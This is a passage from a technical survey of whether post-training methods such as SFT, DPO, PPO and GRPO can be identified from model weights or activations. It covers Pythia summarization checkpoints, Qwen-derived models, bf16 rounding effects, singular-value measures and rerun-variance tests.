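The update counts follow from the batch sizes, with four passes over each batch for PPO. Hugging Face lists a repository for each of the nine released combinations of stage and size, so the four seeds are presumably separate versions within each repository. The seeds have the same numbers at every stage, which suggests that each PPO run started from the SFT model with the same number. An analyst should confirm this by measuring the distance from each PPO model to all four SFT models.

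These checkpoints provide examples of RLHF, filling a gap left by the OLMo and Tülu releases, whose reinforcement learning relied mostly or entirely on automatic checks. A test trained to recognize RLVR should also recognize these PPO stages if it detects reinforcement learning in general. If it misses them, it may be detecting something specific to mathematics problems or Ai2's recipes.

The reward models are also a useful control. They start from an SFT model, as PPO does, and train on the same comparisons as DPO, but with a loss applied only to the score at the end of the summary. Comparing their updates with those of the PPO runs could help separate the effects of preference data and reinforcement learning.

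"PPO" reports both successful and failed runs in this set. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1B runs failed, with KL values of about 50 and 85, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The model had learned to run words together. At those KL values the penalty was only 2.5 and 4.25 points, which the reward model's scores more than offset. An analyst would almost certainly notice such text, but a successful reinforcement learning run wouldn't produce it.

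The successful runs offer much less evidence of how a model was post-trained. In the samples Huang and colleagues examined, most tokens generated by the SFT, PPO and DPO models were also the ones the base model ranked highest. All three differed from the base model mostly at the beginning and end of a summary. PPO summaries were generally longer than SFT ones, but a developer can change answer length in many other ways.

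### A way to test the learning-rate explanation

In the Tülu 3 release, SFT changed more weights than DPO, but it also used a higher learning rate and ran longer, so we can't tell whether the training text caused the difference. Huang and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for every stage, and PPO made more than eight times as many updates as SFT.

The two explanations for sparse updates therefore predict opposite results. If learning rate and number of updates determine how many weights change, PPO should have changed more weights than SFT. If Mukherjee and colleagues are right that the most important factor is how closely the training text resembles the model's own writing, SFT should have changed more, because it trained on human summaries while PPO trained on the model's own. The test is imperfect because the batch sizes differ and PPO starts from a model that has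 already learned the task.

None of the sparsity, leverage or rank tables in the earlier sections includes these checkpoints, and Huang and colleagues evaluated the models' scores and summaries rather than their weights. The 1B PPO repository, cleanrl's *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__ppo__tldr*, has bf16 weights, while the matching SFT repository, cleanrl's *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__sft__tldr*, has 32-bit ones. An analyst comparing the two should round the SFT weights to bf16 before counting unchanged values, as with OLMo 2's 32-bit anchor.

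The base models have a similar problem. EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b-deduped* is in fp16, where representable values near 0.02 are one-eighth as far apart as in bf16. If the SFT model made from it is in bf16, only about one weight in eight could match exactly, even if training had changed nothing.

### Other descendants and their limits

Other Pythia descendants have weaker labels. The card for Hugging Face's *ppo_tldr* lists the 1B SFT model as its anchor and gives a learning rate and batch size matching those of Huang and colleagues, but it describes the training data as "unknown". DatPySci has published 410M models whose names suggest they were trained with IPO, a relative of DPO, at several values of β, but the names alone don't establish the anchor or the recipe.

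*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes SFT followed by PPO on models that include Pythia at 70M, 160M and 410M. The training uses adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and merges the SFT adapter into the base model before PPO begins. Adapters usually confine an update to a few directions, so a measure of the update's rank could distinguish such a PPO stage from Huang and colleagues' PPO because of the adapters, not the reinforcement learning.

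Even the 36 well-labelled checkpoints come from one recipe and one task, summarizing Reddit posts in a few dozen tokens, so they include no post-training on long reasoning, code or conversation. The largest has 6.9 billion weights, and its base model was pretrained on about a twentieth as much text as OLMo 3 7B. Pythia's 2023 architecture runs the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer in parallel, while OLMo and Llama models run them in sequence. Stable rank varied widely between model families in Altaf's experiments, so a threshold set on Pythia may not suit a newer family. The extra pretraining seeds stop at 410M and the PPO models start at 1B, so the effect of chance in pretraining can't be measured at the sizes where PPO was used.

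## Qwen base and instruct releases, and the models others trained from them

Researchers who want newer models than Pythia, longer reasoning and more varied training recipes mostly use Qwen, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba publishes many of them in two versions, a base model and an "instruct" or chat model, and other groups have trained their own models from both. Alibaba's base and instruct pairs are easy to find but poorly labelled. It is usually more informative to pair a Qwen model with one that another group trained from it.

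### What "instruct" leaves out

The label "instruct" describes a model's intended use but not how its developer trained it. A whole training pipeline usually separates an instruct model from its base model. Developers describe these pipelines in technical reports, such as Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

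| Release | Post-training, as the developer describes it |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | SFT, then DPO, then GRPO |
| Qwen3, 235B and 32B | SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, more SFT, then reinforcement learning on general tasks |
| Qwen3, smaller models | distillation from the two larger models |
| Llama 3.1 | six rounds of SFT and DPO, with a reward model choosing many of the SFT answers |
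| Gemma 3 | distillation from a larger instruct model, then reinforcement learning with learned rewards, code execution and mathematics answers |

Labelling all of these "reinforcement learning" would be wrong for Llama 3.1 and most sizes of Qwen3. The method also changes within Qwen3, between 14B and 32B, so in a study of how model size affects updates, a difference between those two sizes could be due to the method instead.

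The smaller Qwen3 models are hard to label because Alibaba trained them by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). Alibaba first trained the students on the teachers' answers, which is ordinary SFT. In the second phase, each student generated its own answers, and Alibaba trained it to bring its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Training on the student's own text resembles reinforcement learning, but nothing scored the answers.

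Knowing the list of stages doesn't help much if only the base and instruct checkpoints are public, because SFT makes up most of the combined update. In the four Qwen base-to-instruct pairs in Altaf's table, between 1.5% and 14% of the weights were unchanged, about what SFT alone would leave.

### Counting unchanged weights in bf16

Third-party models often have better labels, because a group applied one method to a published model. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected the method for counting unchanged weights, then measured update sparsity in fifteen pairs, each made up of a published model and the model trained from it.

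The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used can't suit every weight, because the gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the weight. Around 0.000001, the gap is about 0.0000000075, so a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 moves past more than a hundred storable values but still counts as unchanged under that tolerance.

Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite error. The numbers 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than the tolerance, although bf16 would store both as 1024. This can't happen when both files are already in bf16, because bf16 can't represent either number. For bf16 files, the fixed tolerance can therefore only overstate sparsity, and only for weights with magnitude below about 0.002, where the gap between adjacent bf16 values is smaller than the tolerance.

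Their replacement scales with the weight. A weight counts as unchanged if

|w_after − w_anchor| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w_after|, |w_anchor|)

Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.4%. The test is therefore equivalent to checking whether the two files hold exactly the same number. Shiromani's counts in the earlier sections use the same criterion.

The table lists all fifteen pairs. "R1-Distill" is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning text. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty, and REINFORCE++ is another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

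| Anchor | Checkpoint after the stage | Method | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | mixed | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B base | Klear-Reasoner 8B SFT | SFT | mathematics, code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B base | UniReason 14B SFT | SFT | mathematics | 18.8% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR 1.5B | GRPO | mathematics | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepCoder 1.5B | GRPO | code | 45.5% |
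| R1-Distill 1.5B | Archer-Code 1.5B | GRPO | code | 52.5% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Nvidia ProRL | GRPO | mixed | 38.4% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Nvidia ProRL v2 | REINFORCE++ | mixed | 36.3% |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B SFT | Klear-Reasoner 8B | GRPO | mathematics, code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 8B base | GT-Qwen3 8B | GRPO | mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 8B base | Zhu and colleagues' own run | DAPO | mathematics | 79.7% |
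| Qwen3 14B base | UniReason 14B RL | GRPO | mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Polaris 4B | DAPO | mathematics | 79.3% |
| R1-Distill 7B | Polaris 7B | DAPO | mathematics | 61.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | mathematics | 91.7% |

SFT left 0.6 to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36.3 to 91.7% unchanged. The ranges don't overlap, but the evidence is limited, even with fifteen rows, because every model descends from Qwen, five of the twelve reinforcement-learning runs start from the same anchor, and only three rows are SFT stages. The table also has no DPO stages, and in the Tülu and OLMo releases DPO left a similar share of the weights unchanged as reinforcement learning did.

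The gap might close with longer training. The first ProRL model trained for more than 3,000 steps, and the two ProRL models have the lowest shares of unchanged weights of any reinforcement-learning run. The other three runs from the same anchor left 45.5 to 53.8% unchanged. The highest share, 91.7%, comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, so many of its weights may have received fewer updates.

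The two 14B rows are the best comparison in the set. Both models started from Qwen3 14B base, and Zhu and colleagues chose them because they do about equally well on mathematics. A better score therefore can't explain why one run changed 81% of the weights and the other 32%, though the learning rate might. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gave SFT and reinforcement learning the same amount of data and the same number of steps, on Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning still changed the weights substantially less, which makes run length a less likely explanation, but different learning rates would give the same result even with equal steps.

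### What rounding does to a weight of 0.01

Near 0.01, bf16 can represent 0.009949, 0.010010 and 0.010071, which are about 0.000061 apart. A bf16 file therefore stores a weight of 0.01 as 0.010010. Training has to move the weight by about half a gap, or 0.00003, before the stored value changes.

Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in their runs. Adam moves a weight by about that much per step, so this weight would need about 31 steps in the same direction to round to the next value. After ten steps it would be at 0.010020, which rounds back to 0.010010, and an analyst would count it as unchanged. Seven steps would be enough at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate of Tülu 3's 8B SFT stage, and one step would be enough at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

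This assumes that the trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps add up. If the trainer keeps the weights in bf16 throughout, rounding erases each step of 0.000001, and the weight would still be at 0.010010 after 10,000 steps.

If the developer instead trained and published in 32 bits, the change would show after a single step. So the same training method may or may not change this weight, depending on the learning rate and number format.

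Experiments agree with the arithmetic. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate of a reinforcement-learning run, most of the sparsity disappeared, though they give no figures. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that most of it vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits. Shiromani's controlled runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B show the effect directly. With 32-bit weights, SFT, DPO and GRPO all left 0% unchanged, even at the lowest learning rates. Keeping the weights in bf16 gave very different counts:

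| Learning rate | SFT, weights kept in bf16 | DPO, weights kept in bf16 | Either method, 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% unchanged | 99% unchanged | 0% unchanged |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% | 37% | 0% |

(Other seeds at the highest rate reached 46%.)

At each learning rate, the two methods differ by at most one percentage point. An SFT run at 5 × 10⁻⁶ left more weights unchanged than eleven of the twelve reinforcement-learning models in the previous table. Even at 5 × 10⁻⁵, SFT matched the ProRL models. A classifier trained to treat dense updates as SFT and sparse updates as reinforcement learning would have misclassified all three SFT runs. This can happen without any attempt to deceive, because it is common to load a model in bf16 and pass it to a standard trainer.

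An analyst may be able to tell when a model was trained without a 32-bit copy of its weights. When weights are kept only in bf16, those larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate can't move. In a 40-step check at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Shiromani found that no weight above 0.003 had moved. A 32-bit copy would let larger weights move gradually towards the next bf16 value. Plotting the share of changed weights against their size should show a sharp cutoff if there was no 32-bit copy, and the cutoff's position would give a rough estimate of the learning rate. Nobody has yet tried this on released models with unknown recipes.

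### Is sparsity a sign of the method or of its usual learning rate?

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, offer a simple reason why reinforcement learning looks sparse. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, so training was trying to change nearly all of them. Yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value from one step to the next. (This is a count per step. Over a whole run, small changes accumulate and many more weights end up with new values.)

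They attribute the difference in sparsity between reinforcement learning and SFT to the learning rate. In their runs, GRPO became unstable at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Developers generally use lower rates for reinforcement learning than for SFT, and if this explanation is right, sparsity identifies reinforcement learning only because of that practice.

Zhu and colleagues agree that bf16 exaggerates the sparsity, but don't think it is the cause. Their trainer accumulated updates in 32 bits, so steady updates in one direction would eventually have changed a weight's value in the file. In 300 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight could move by up to about 0.0003, ten times the movement needed to change the stored value of a weight of 0.01. If most weights kept their stored values, their updates must have been much smaller than that or mostly cancelled out.

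That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is special, because SFT updates at the same learning rate might cancel out just as much. Shiromani's 32-bit runs could nearly settle the question, because they include SFT, DPO and GRPO checkpoints at similar displacements. One could round those checkpoints and the base to bf16, then count the unchanged weights to see whether any difference between methods remains.

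A low share of unchanged weights is more informative than a high one. If reinforcement learning requires low learning rates, an ordinary reinforcement-learning run saved in bf16 will leave many weights unchanged. A stage that left 1% unchanged is therefore unlikely to be a short reinforcement-learning run, while one that left 80% unchanged could be reinforcement learning, DPO, or SFT at a low learning rate or in bf16.

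### Singular values before and after training

Researchers have also looked for a trace that depends less on rounding. The section on OLMo 2 described the singular values of an update. Zhu and colleagues computed the singular values of the full weight matrices instead, before and after training, and compared them using the normalized shift

‖σ(after) − σ(anchor)‖ / ‖σ(anchor)‖

where σ lists a matrix's singular values from largest to smallest. If a toy matrix has singular values of 4 and 3 before training and 4 and 3.05 after, the shift is 0.05/5, or 1%. They also measured how far the strongest directions had rotated. In the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models and the R1-Distill 1.5B line, reinforcement learning barely changed the singular values and rotated the directions slightly. SFT changed both much more.

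They explain this with a three-part theory. Each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, which limits how far the weights can move. The structure left by pretraining steers the weight changes away from the model's strongest directions, and bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes.

A later paper with the same first author weakens the second part. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, asked how much a random update would change the singular values. A matrix with 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns has 2.56 million weights but only 1,600 singular values. A random update therefore puts only about 1/1,600 of its squared length into changing them, which is about 2.5% of its length. They correct for this with

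κ = (mn/q) · ‖diag(U₀ᵀ Δ V₀)‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the update, m and n are the numbers of rows and columns, and q is the smaller of the two. U₀ and V₀ hold the anchor's output and input directions, and the diagonal entries show how much the update changes each singular value, to a first approximation. A random update has an average κ of 1. An update that actively avoided changing the singular values would have a κ well below 1.

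For the long ProRL run, κ averaged between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, so reinforcement learning preserved the singular values about as well as random noise would have. For the earlier SFT stage, which turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into R1-Distill 1.5B, the averages ranged from 89 to 1,364. In this example, reinforcement learning is recognizable mainly because it lacks the distinctive trace that SFT leaves.

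Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could cause part of the SFT trace. *ISO* describes the change as a contraction of the singular values, which weight decay would produce. By the formula, an update that only shrank a matrix by a fixed percentage would have a κ equal to the larger of m and n, which is more than a thousand in many models. Repeating SFT without weight decay would show how much of the contrast remains.

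Another weakness of the ProRL comparison is that its two stages start from different anchors. Both runs in the Qwen3 14B pair started from the same base, so the starting point can't explain differences between them, but their recipes can still differ in learning rate, length and data.

Other researchers have found much less contrast. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that SFT and reinforcement learning both changed the singular values of the attention matrices by at most 0.005 and rotated the singular vectors in almost the same way. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes the same small changes in nearly the same words, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. The second paper's SFT figures cover only the part of the stage after an intermediate checkpoint, so they would understate the change over the full stage.

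Much of the disagreement may come from how far each run moved the weights. *GRRR* (2026) compared 29 training stages by the largest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value. That change was under 0.3% in SFT runs with a relative displacement below 0.04, but reached 8.6% in the most aggressive SFT run, which had a displacement of 0.29. Four reinforcement-learning runs from base models stayed below 0.04%, but a fifth, trained with GRPO, reached 1.29%, so no single threshold on this measure would separate all the SFT runs from all the reinforcement-learning runs.

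One of the four low values comes from RAFT-Zero, a run that applies the SFT loss to the model's own best answers. *GRRR* classifies it as reinforcement learning, and its singular values fit that label, but a developer who had promised "no reinforcement learning" might well argue that this method doesn't count.

### Where the changes land

Five of the pairs in the table share R1-Distill 1.5B as their anchor, so Zhu and colleagues could check whether reinforcement learning changes the same weights each time. They compared the runs two at a time, dividing the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the 13th block of the network, the average overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes fell in similar bands of rows and columns even though the runs used different data and algorithms.

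An analyst could use this by running reinforcement learning from a suspect model's anchor and comparing which weights changed. But someone would first have to show that SFT and DPO change different weights, because the overlap figures cover only reinforcement learning. A smaller update is enough to change a small weight in bf16, so any two lightly trained models should overlap in their small weights. The figure for chance overlap doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if every weight in a matrix were equally likely to change.

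The same problem affects their finding that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights", the ones that matter most in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. These tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights. To test whether the model's structure guides the updates, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B base without changing what the model computes. In those layers, the overlap between the positions that reinforcement learning changed and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance. But the rotation and reordering also changed which positions held small weights, so rounding alone could have lowered the overlap. Repeating the comparison with 32-bit weights would help separate the two explanations.

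### Agent tasks leave the same trace as mathematics

Most of these runs trained models to solve mathematics or code problems. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents, which take many steps and use tools such as a web browser. A regulator might care more about agents than about models trained on mathematics, so a way to distinguish the two from their weights would be useful.

Zhu and colleagues examined six agent models whose starting checkpoints are known. Developers trained three from Qwen3-8B for web research, deep search and software engineering, and three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for planning, online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulator. In all six, the singular values barely changed, the strongest directions rotated only slightly, and the weight updates avoided the principal weights. The mathematics models had shown the same pattern, so an analyst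 can't use it to tell whether a developer trained a model to act as an agent.

They also found the pattern in two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO. They take this as a sign that their theory extends to training on human preferences. However, the theory assumes that the model learns from answers it has just generated, whereas DPO and SimPO train on fixed pairs of answers. Any small update to a well-trained model may produce the same pattern, which would fit the κ values near 1.

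## Repeated training runs on Qwen3-1.7B: how much two runs of one recipe differ

Most of the comparisons so far use one run of each recipe, so part of the difference between an anchor and its successor may come from chance variation between runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation by training one small model several times with SFT, DPO and GRPO. They compared activations instead of weights, so their test requires running both the anchor and the trained model on the same text.

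### From prompts to a graph

Chen and colleagues gave every model the same 500 passages, each cut to 64 tokens, from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They recorded each model's activations in layers 14 and 22 at the last token of each passage.

Activations are long lists of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to recognizable patterns, such as digits or web-page boilerplate. The autoencoders in this study have 32,768 features per layer, with 50 active at a time. Chen and colleagues trained them only on the base model and applied them to every checkpoint, so a given feature number always refers to the same direction in the activations.

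They then linked features that were active in the same passage. The strength of each link was the strength of a feature in layer 14 multiplied by the strength of a feature in layer 22. They kept the largest 2,000 of up to 2,500 links per passage, averaged the links over all 500 passages, and kept the 10,000 strongest. The resulting graph shows which features tend to occur together, but not whether one causes another.

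The distance between two graphs is

graph distance = 1 − (links in both graphs) / (links in at least one)

If two graphs have four links each and share three, they have five distinct links in total, and the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. For graphs of 10,000 links each, a distance of 0.06 means about 310 links have changed.

The rerun band is the range of distances between pairs of runs of one recipe. A trained model lies outside its band if it is further from the base than any two runs are from each other.

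### What the runs showed

The training task was function calling, in which the model turns a request into a correctly formatted command for a program. Each SFT run trained an adapter with 0.37% as many weights as the model, using 900 examples and 29 steps. Four of these runs had new seeds, and a fifth was an earlier run of the same recipe.

The DPO runs used the same kind of adapter and 398 preference pairs. Chen and colleagues trained four runs for 12 steps and another four for 60 steps, with a measurement at step 29. The GRPO runs updated all the model's weights, used a reward for correct calls, and lasted 100 to 300 steps. One of the six GRPO checkpoints no longer exists, so the final comparison uses the other five. One of those five was trained with an extra term in its reward.

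| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base to trained model | Models outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022 to 0.026 | 0.044 to 0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 12 steps | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 | 1 of 4 |
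| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 60 steps | 0.029 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 to 300 steps | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT changed the graph by clearly more than chance on both models. But the distance between two SFT runs on Qwen was more than half their distance from the base model. A researcher with only one run could easily attribute some of the changed links to SFT even though another run wouldn't have changed them.

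SFT is also detectable without an adapter. When Chen and colleagues repeated SFT with all weights trainable, the distance from the base rose to between 0.308 and 0.319, while reruns differed by 0.095 to 0.126. Training all the weights moved the graph about five times as far as training an adapter with the same data, steps and learning rate. A threshold set on adapter runs would therefore be of little use for fully trained models.

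DPO is at the edge of its band. Its distance from the base barely changed between 12 and 60 steps, while the number of models outside the band went from three to one and back to three. In four more 29-step runs that also shuffled the data, no models fell outside the band.

At 29 steps, the SFT and DPO distances don't overlap, and the SFT mean is 1.8 times the DPO mean. But SFT had ten times the learning rate and more data, the same problem as in the Tülu 3 comparison. The DPO and GRPO distances do overlap, so this measure, like the weight measures in earlier sections, separates SFT from DPO and reinforcement learning but doesn't separate those two from each other.

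### GRPO's trace may be there but hidden

All five GRPO models lie inside their band, but GRPO did change the model's internals. The GRPO checkpoint that Chen and colleagues tested got 89 to 90% of 100 held-out function-calling problems right, compared with 53% for the base. They also measured the average change in activations directly, which was 25.5 for GRPO and 41.9 for SFT, in the same units.

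Trained models can lie inside the band even if every run made some of the same changes. Suppose each GRPO run makes the same 50 link replacements, plus 100 that no other run makes. Each trained model then differs from the base by 150 links, but any two runs differ from each other by 200, so all the models would lie inside the band.

The GRPO band also mixes runs of different lengths and two versions of the reward. This probably makes it wider than a band from runs of one recipe, and a wider band makes effects harder to detect. Chen and colleagues didn't set a size below which they would count a change as negligible, so they report only that they failed to detect GRPO and don't claim that its effect is zero.

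The prompts could matter too, since general web text may not reveal what a model learned about function calls. Chen and colleagues tried function-calling prompts, but the distances between GRPO runs then ranged from 0.18 to 0.33, a spread about 25 times as wide as on general text. Even SFT's effect could no longer be distinguished from that variation, so the test couldn't have detected a GRPO effect of similar size to SFT's.

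An inspector who used this test to check a promise of "no reinforcement learning" would have cleared all five GRPO models.

### What four reruns can certify

SFT's distance from the base is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the standard deviation comes from six distances among four runs, and the distances aren't independent, since each run appears in three of them. Chen and colleagues use the figure only to describe the size of the gap.

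They derive a more cautious limit from how often chance alone would put the base outside the band. If SFT had no effect beyond the usual variation between runs, the base would behave like a fifth run. A checkpoint is the odd one out if its distance to each of the other four is larger than every distance among those four.

Only one checkpoint can be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for a third checkpoint C, the distance A–C would have to be larger than B–C, and B–C larger than A–C. Since each of the five is equally likely to be the odd one, the chance that it is the base is at most 1/5. In general, with k reruns that all lie outside the band,

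p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

With k = 4, the lowest p-value this argument can guarantee is 0.2, however large the gap. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the band, which lowers the limit to 1/21, just under 0.05.

In this argument, the base counts as one more run, although every run started from it. If runs drifted from the base in unrelated directions, they would normally end up further from each other than from the base, and the base would fall outside the band less than 1 time in 5. Chen and colleagues don't claim this holds for their graphs.

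Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and one group has all the larger distances in only two of them. If the recipes don't differ, the complete separation of SFT and DPO at 29 steps therefore has a probability of at most 2/70, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues calculated this probability after seeing the separation. The separation shows only that the two recipes differ, and the learning rate could explain the difference.

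### Releases with one run per stage

Most labelled pairs in earlier sections have no reruns, so they have no band for run-to-run variation. Tülu 3 comes slightly closer to having reruns, because Ai2 trained two RLVR models from the same 8B DPO checkpoint, one with PPO and one with GRPO. Chen and colleagues built graphs for the whole sequence.

| Tülu 3 8B models compared | Graph distance |
|---|---|
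| Base and SFT | 0.331 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.204 |
| DPO and RLVR with PPO | 0.042 |
| DPO and RLVR with GRPO | 0.094 |
| The two RLVR models | 0.097 |

Neither RLVR model is further from the DPO checkpoint than the two RLVR models are from each other, so this comparison doesn't detect RLVR either. Even if both had been further away, the lowest possible p-value with two runs is 1/3. The two runs also aren't true reruns, since Ai2 changed the algorithm and several settings between them. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the Tülu results as a consistency check.

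DPO had a far larger effect on Tülu than on Qwen3-1.7B (0.204 against about 0.033). Tülu's DPO stage trained all the weights on almost 700 times as many pairs, so the weak Qwen result can't be taken as typical of DPO. DPO also changed Tülu's graph about five times as much as PPO did, which fits Shiromani's leverage measurements, in which DPO changed the predictions far more than PPO.

Chen and colleagues estimate that two or three reruns of Tülu's DPO stage would take tens of GPU-hours, more than the roughly 35 they spent on their original experiments. Some existing reruns could be used sooner. Shiromani repeated OLMo 2's DPO stage twice, which makes three runs with Ai2's release, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/4. Huang and colleagues published four PPO seeds at each Pythia size, for which the lowest would be 1/5.

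Chen and colleagues left out OLMo 2 because nobody has published a sparse autoencoder for its base model, but their control suggests that the test may not need one. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with 32,768 random directions, SFT still stood out from the GRPO band about as clearly as before. They tried only one random set, but using random directions could make the test usable on any open model.

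### A signature that was already in the base

Chen and colleagues also show how a researcher without an anchor could mistake a strong concentration of link weight for a mark of reinforcement learning. In the graph of a GRPO model, the top 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the total link weight. Randomly reassigning the weights among the links of the base graph gives a share of only about 33%.

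The concentration is 42.7% in the base model and 41.6% in the SFT model, so almost all of it was there before Chen and colleagues did any training.

Their base may not be a base model. They call it Qwen3-1.7B and describe it as pretrained, but Alibaba uses that name for its post-trained model and calls the base Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they first sampled answers from it for the DPO pairs, all 900 were reasoning monologues, which is more typical of a post-trained model. If they did start from the post-trained model, the comparisons between reruns still hold, but the Qwen figures can't show that the concentration came from pretraining.

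Evidence from other families makes that explanation likely anyway. In Google's Gemma 2 2B base, the top 1% of features receive 34.7% of the weight. In the Tülu sequence, a standard measure of inequality was 0.780 for the Llama base and rose by at most 0.009 at any later stage. A classifier that used concentration would therefore mostly identify the base model.

Chen and colleagues looked at links that were present in the base model and all six original GRPO models but missing from the SFT model. Links to a single feature made up 63% of the lost weight. This feature responds to numbers, whitespace and markup, and is active on 62% of tokens. SFT may have trained the model to make less use of boilerplate.

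But a missing link doesn't show that the model works differently. Removing the features that feed this one changed its activity by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model, so their influence was no weaker after SFT. Chen and colleagues also note that their SFT data was narrow. They cite work by Minder and others in which narrow fine-tuning left clear traces in activations, and mixing in pretraining text largely removed them. A developer might be able to weaken the SFT signature the same way.

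### The type of GPU changes the graph

Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the effect of DPO grew with training. In an earlier version of the study, none of the four DPO models was outside the band at 12 steps, two were at 29 and all four were at 60. They later found that they had built the base graph on one type of Nvidia GPU and most of the trained models' graphs on others. When they rebuilt every graph on the same type, the counts became three, one and three. One GRPO model that had been just outside its band also moved inside.

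Rebuilding a graph on the same type of GPU gave exactly the same links. Switching GPU types changed the graph by 0.030 to 0.037, even with the same model, code and text. Chen and colleagues think small rounding differences reorder the links near the 10,000-link cutoff.

That is about the distance between the base and the DPO or GRPO models. The graph may therefore have a noise floor of roughly 0.03, which almost any small change to the model would reach. This would explain why the DPO distance didn't grow between 12 and 60 steps, and why it is so close to the distance between reruns. Adding tiny random changes to the base's weights and rebuilding the graph would test this. If that distance were also near 0.03, the DPO and GRPO bands would mainly reflect the graph's sensitivity to small changes.

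Two DPO runs with the same seed, data and GPU matched for five steps and then diverged. Anyone who audits a model by repeating its training run would need to allow for differences in the weights.

### Other studies of activations

Two other studies from 2026 also found that SFT changes a model's internals more than reinforcement learning does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one model with each method, using the same base and identical data, which removes a common confound. SFT quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning largely kept the base's features and changed them gradually.

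In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined which attention heads a model uses for a task. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. SFT reorganized them more than reinforcement learning did, although reinforcement learning moved the output probabilities further from the starting model's. A test based only on outputs could therefore rank the two methods in the opposite order from a test of the models' internals. According to Chen and colleagues, the reinforcement learning in that study started from the SFT model, so the two methods didn't start from the same model.

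In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three instruct models with PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. They then tested how well a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers using the models' activations. GRPO and KTO made this easier, PPO and SimPO left it about the same, and DPO and ORPO made it harder in the Llama and Qwen models. Although PPO and GRPO are both reinforcement learning methods, PPO's effect was closer to SimPO's and GRPO's was closer to KTO's, and both SimPO and KTO train on fixed answers. Some effects also changed with the model family.

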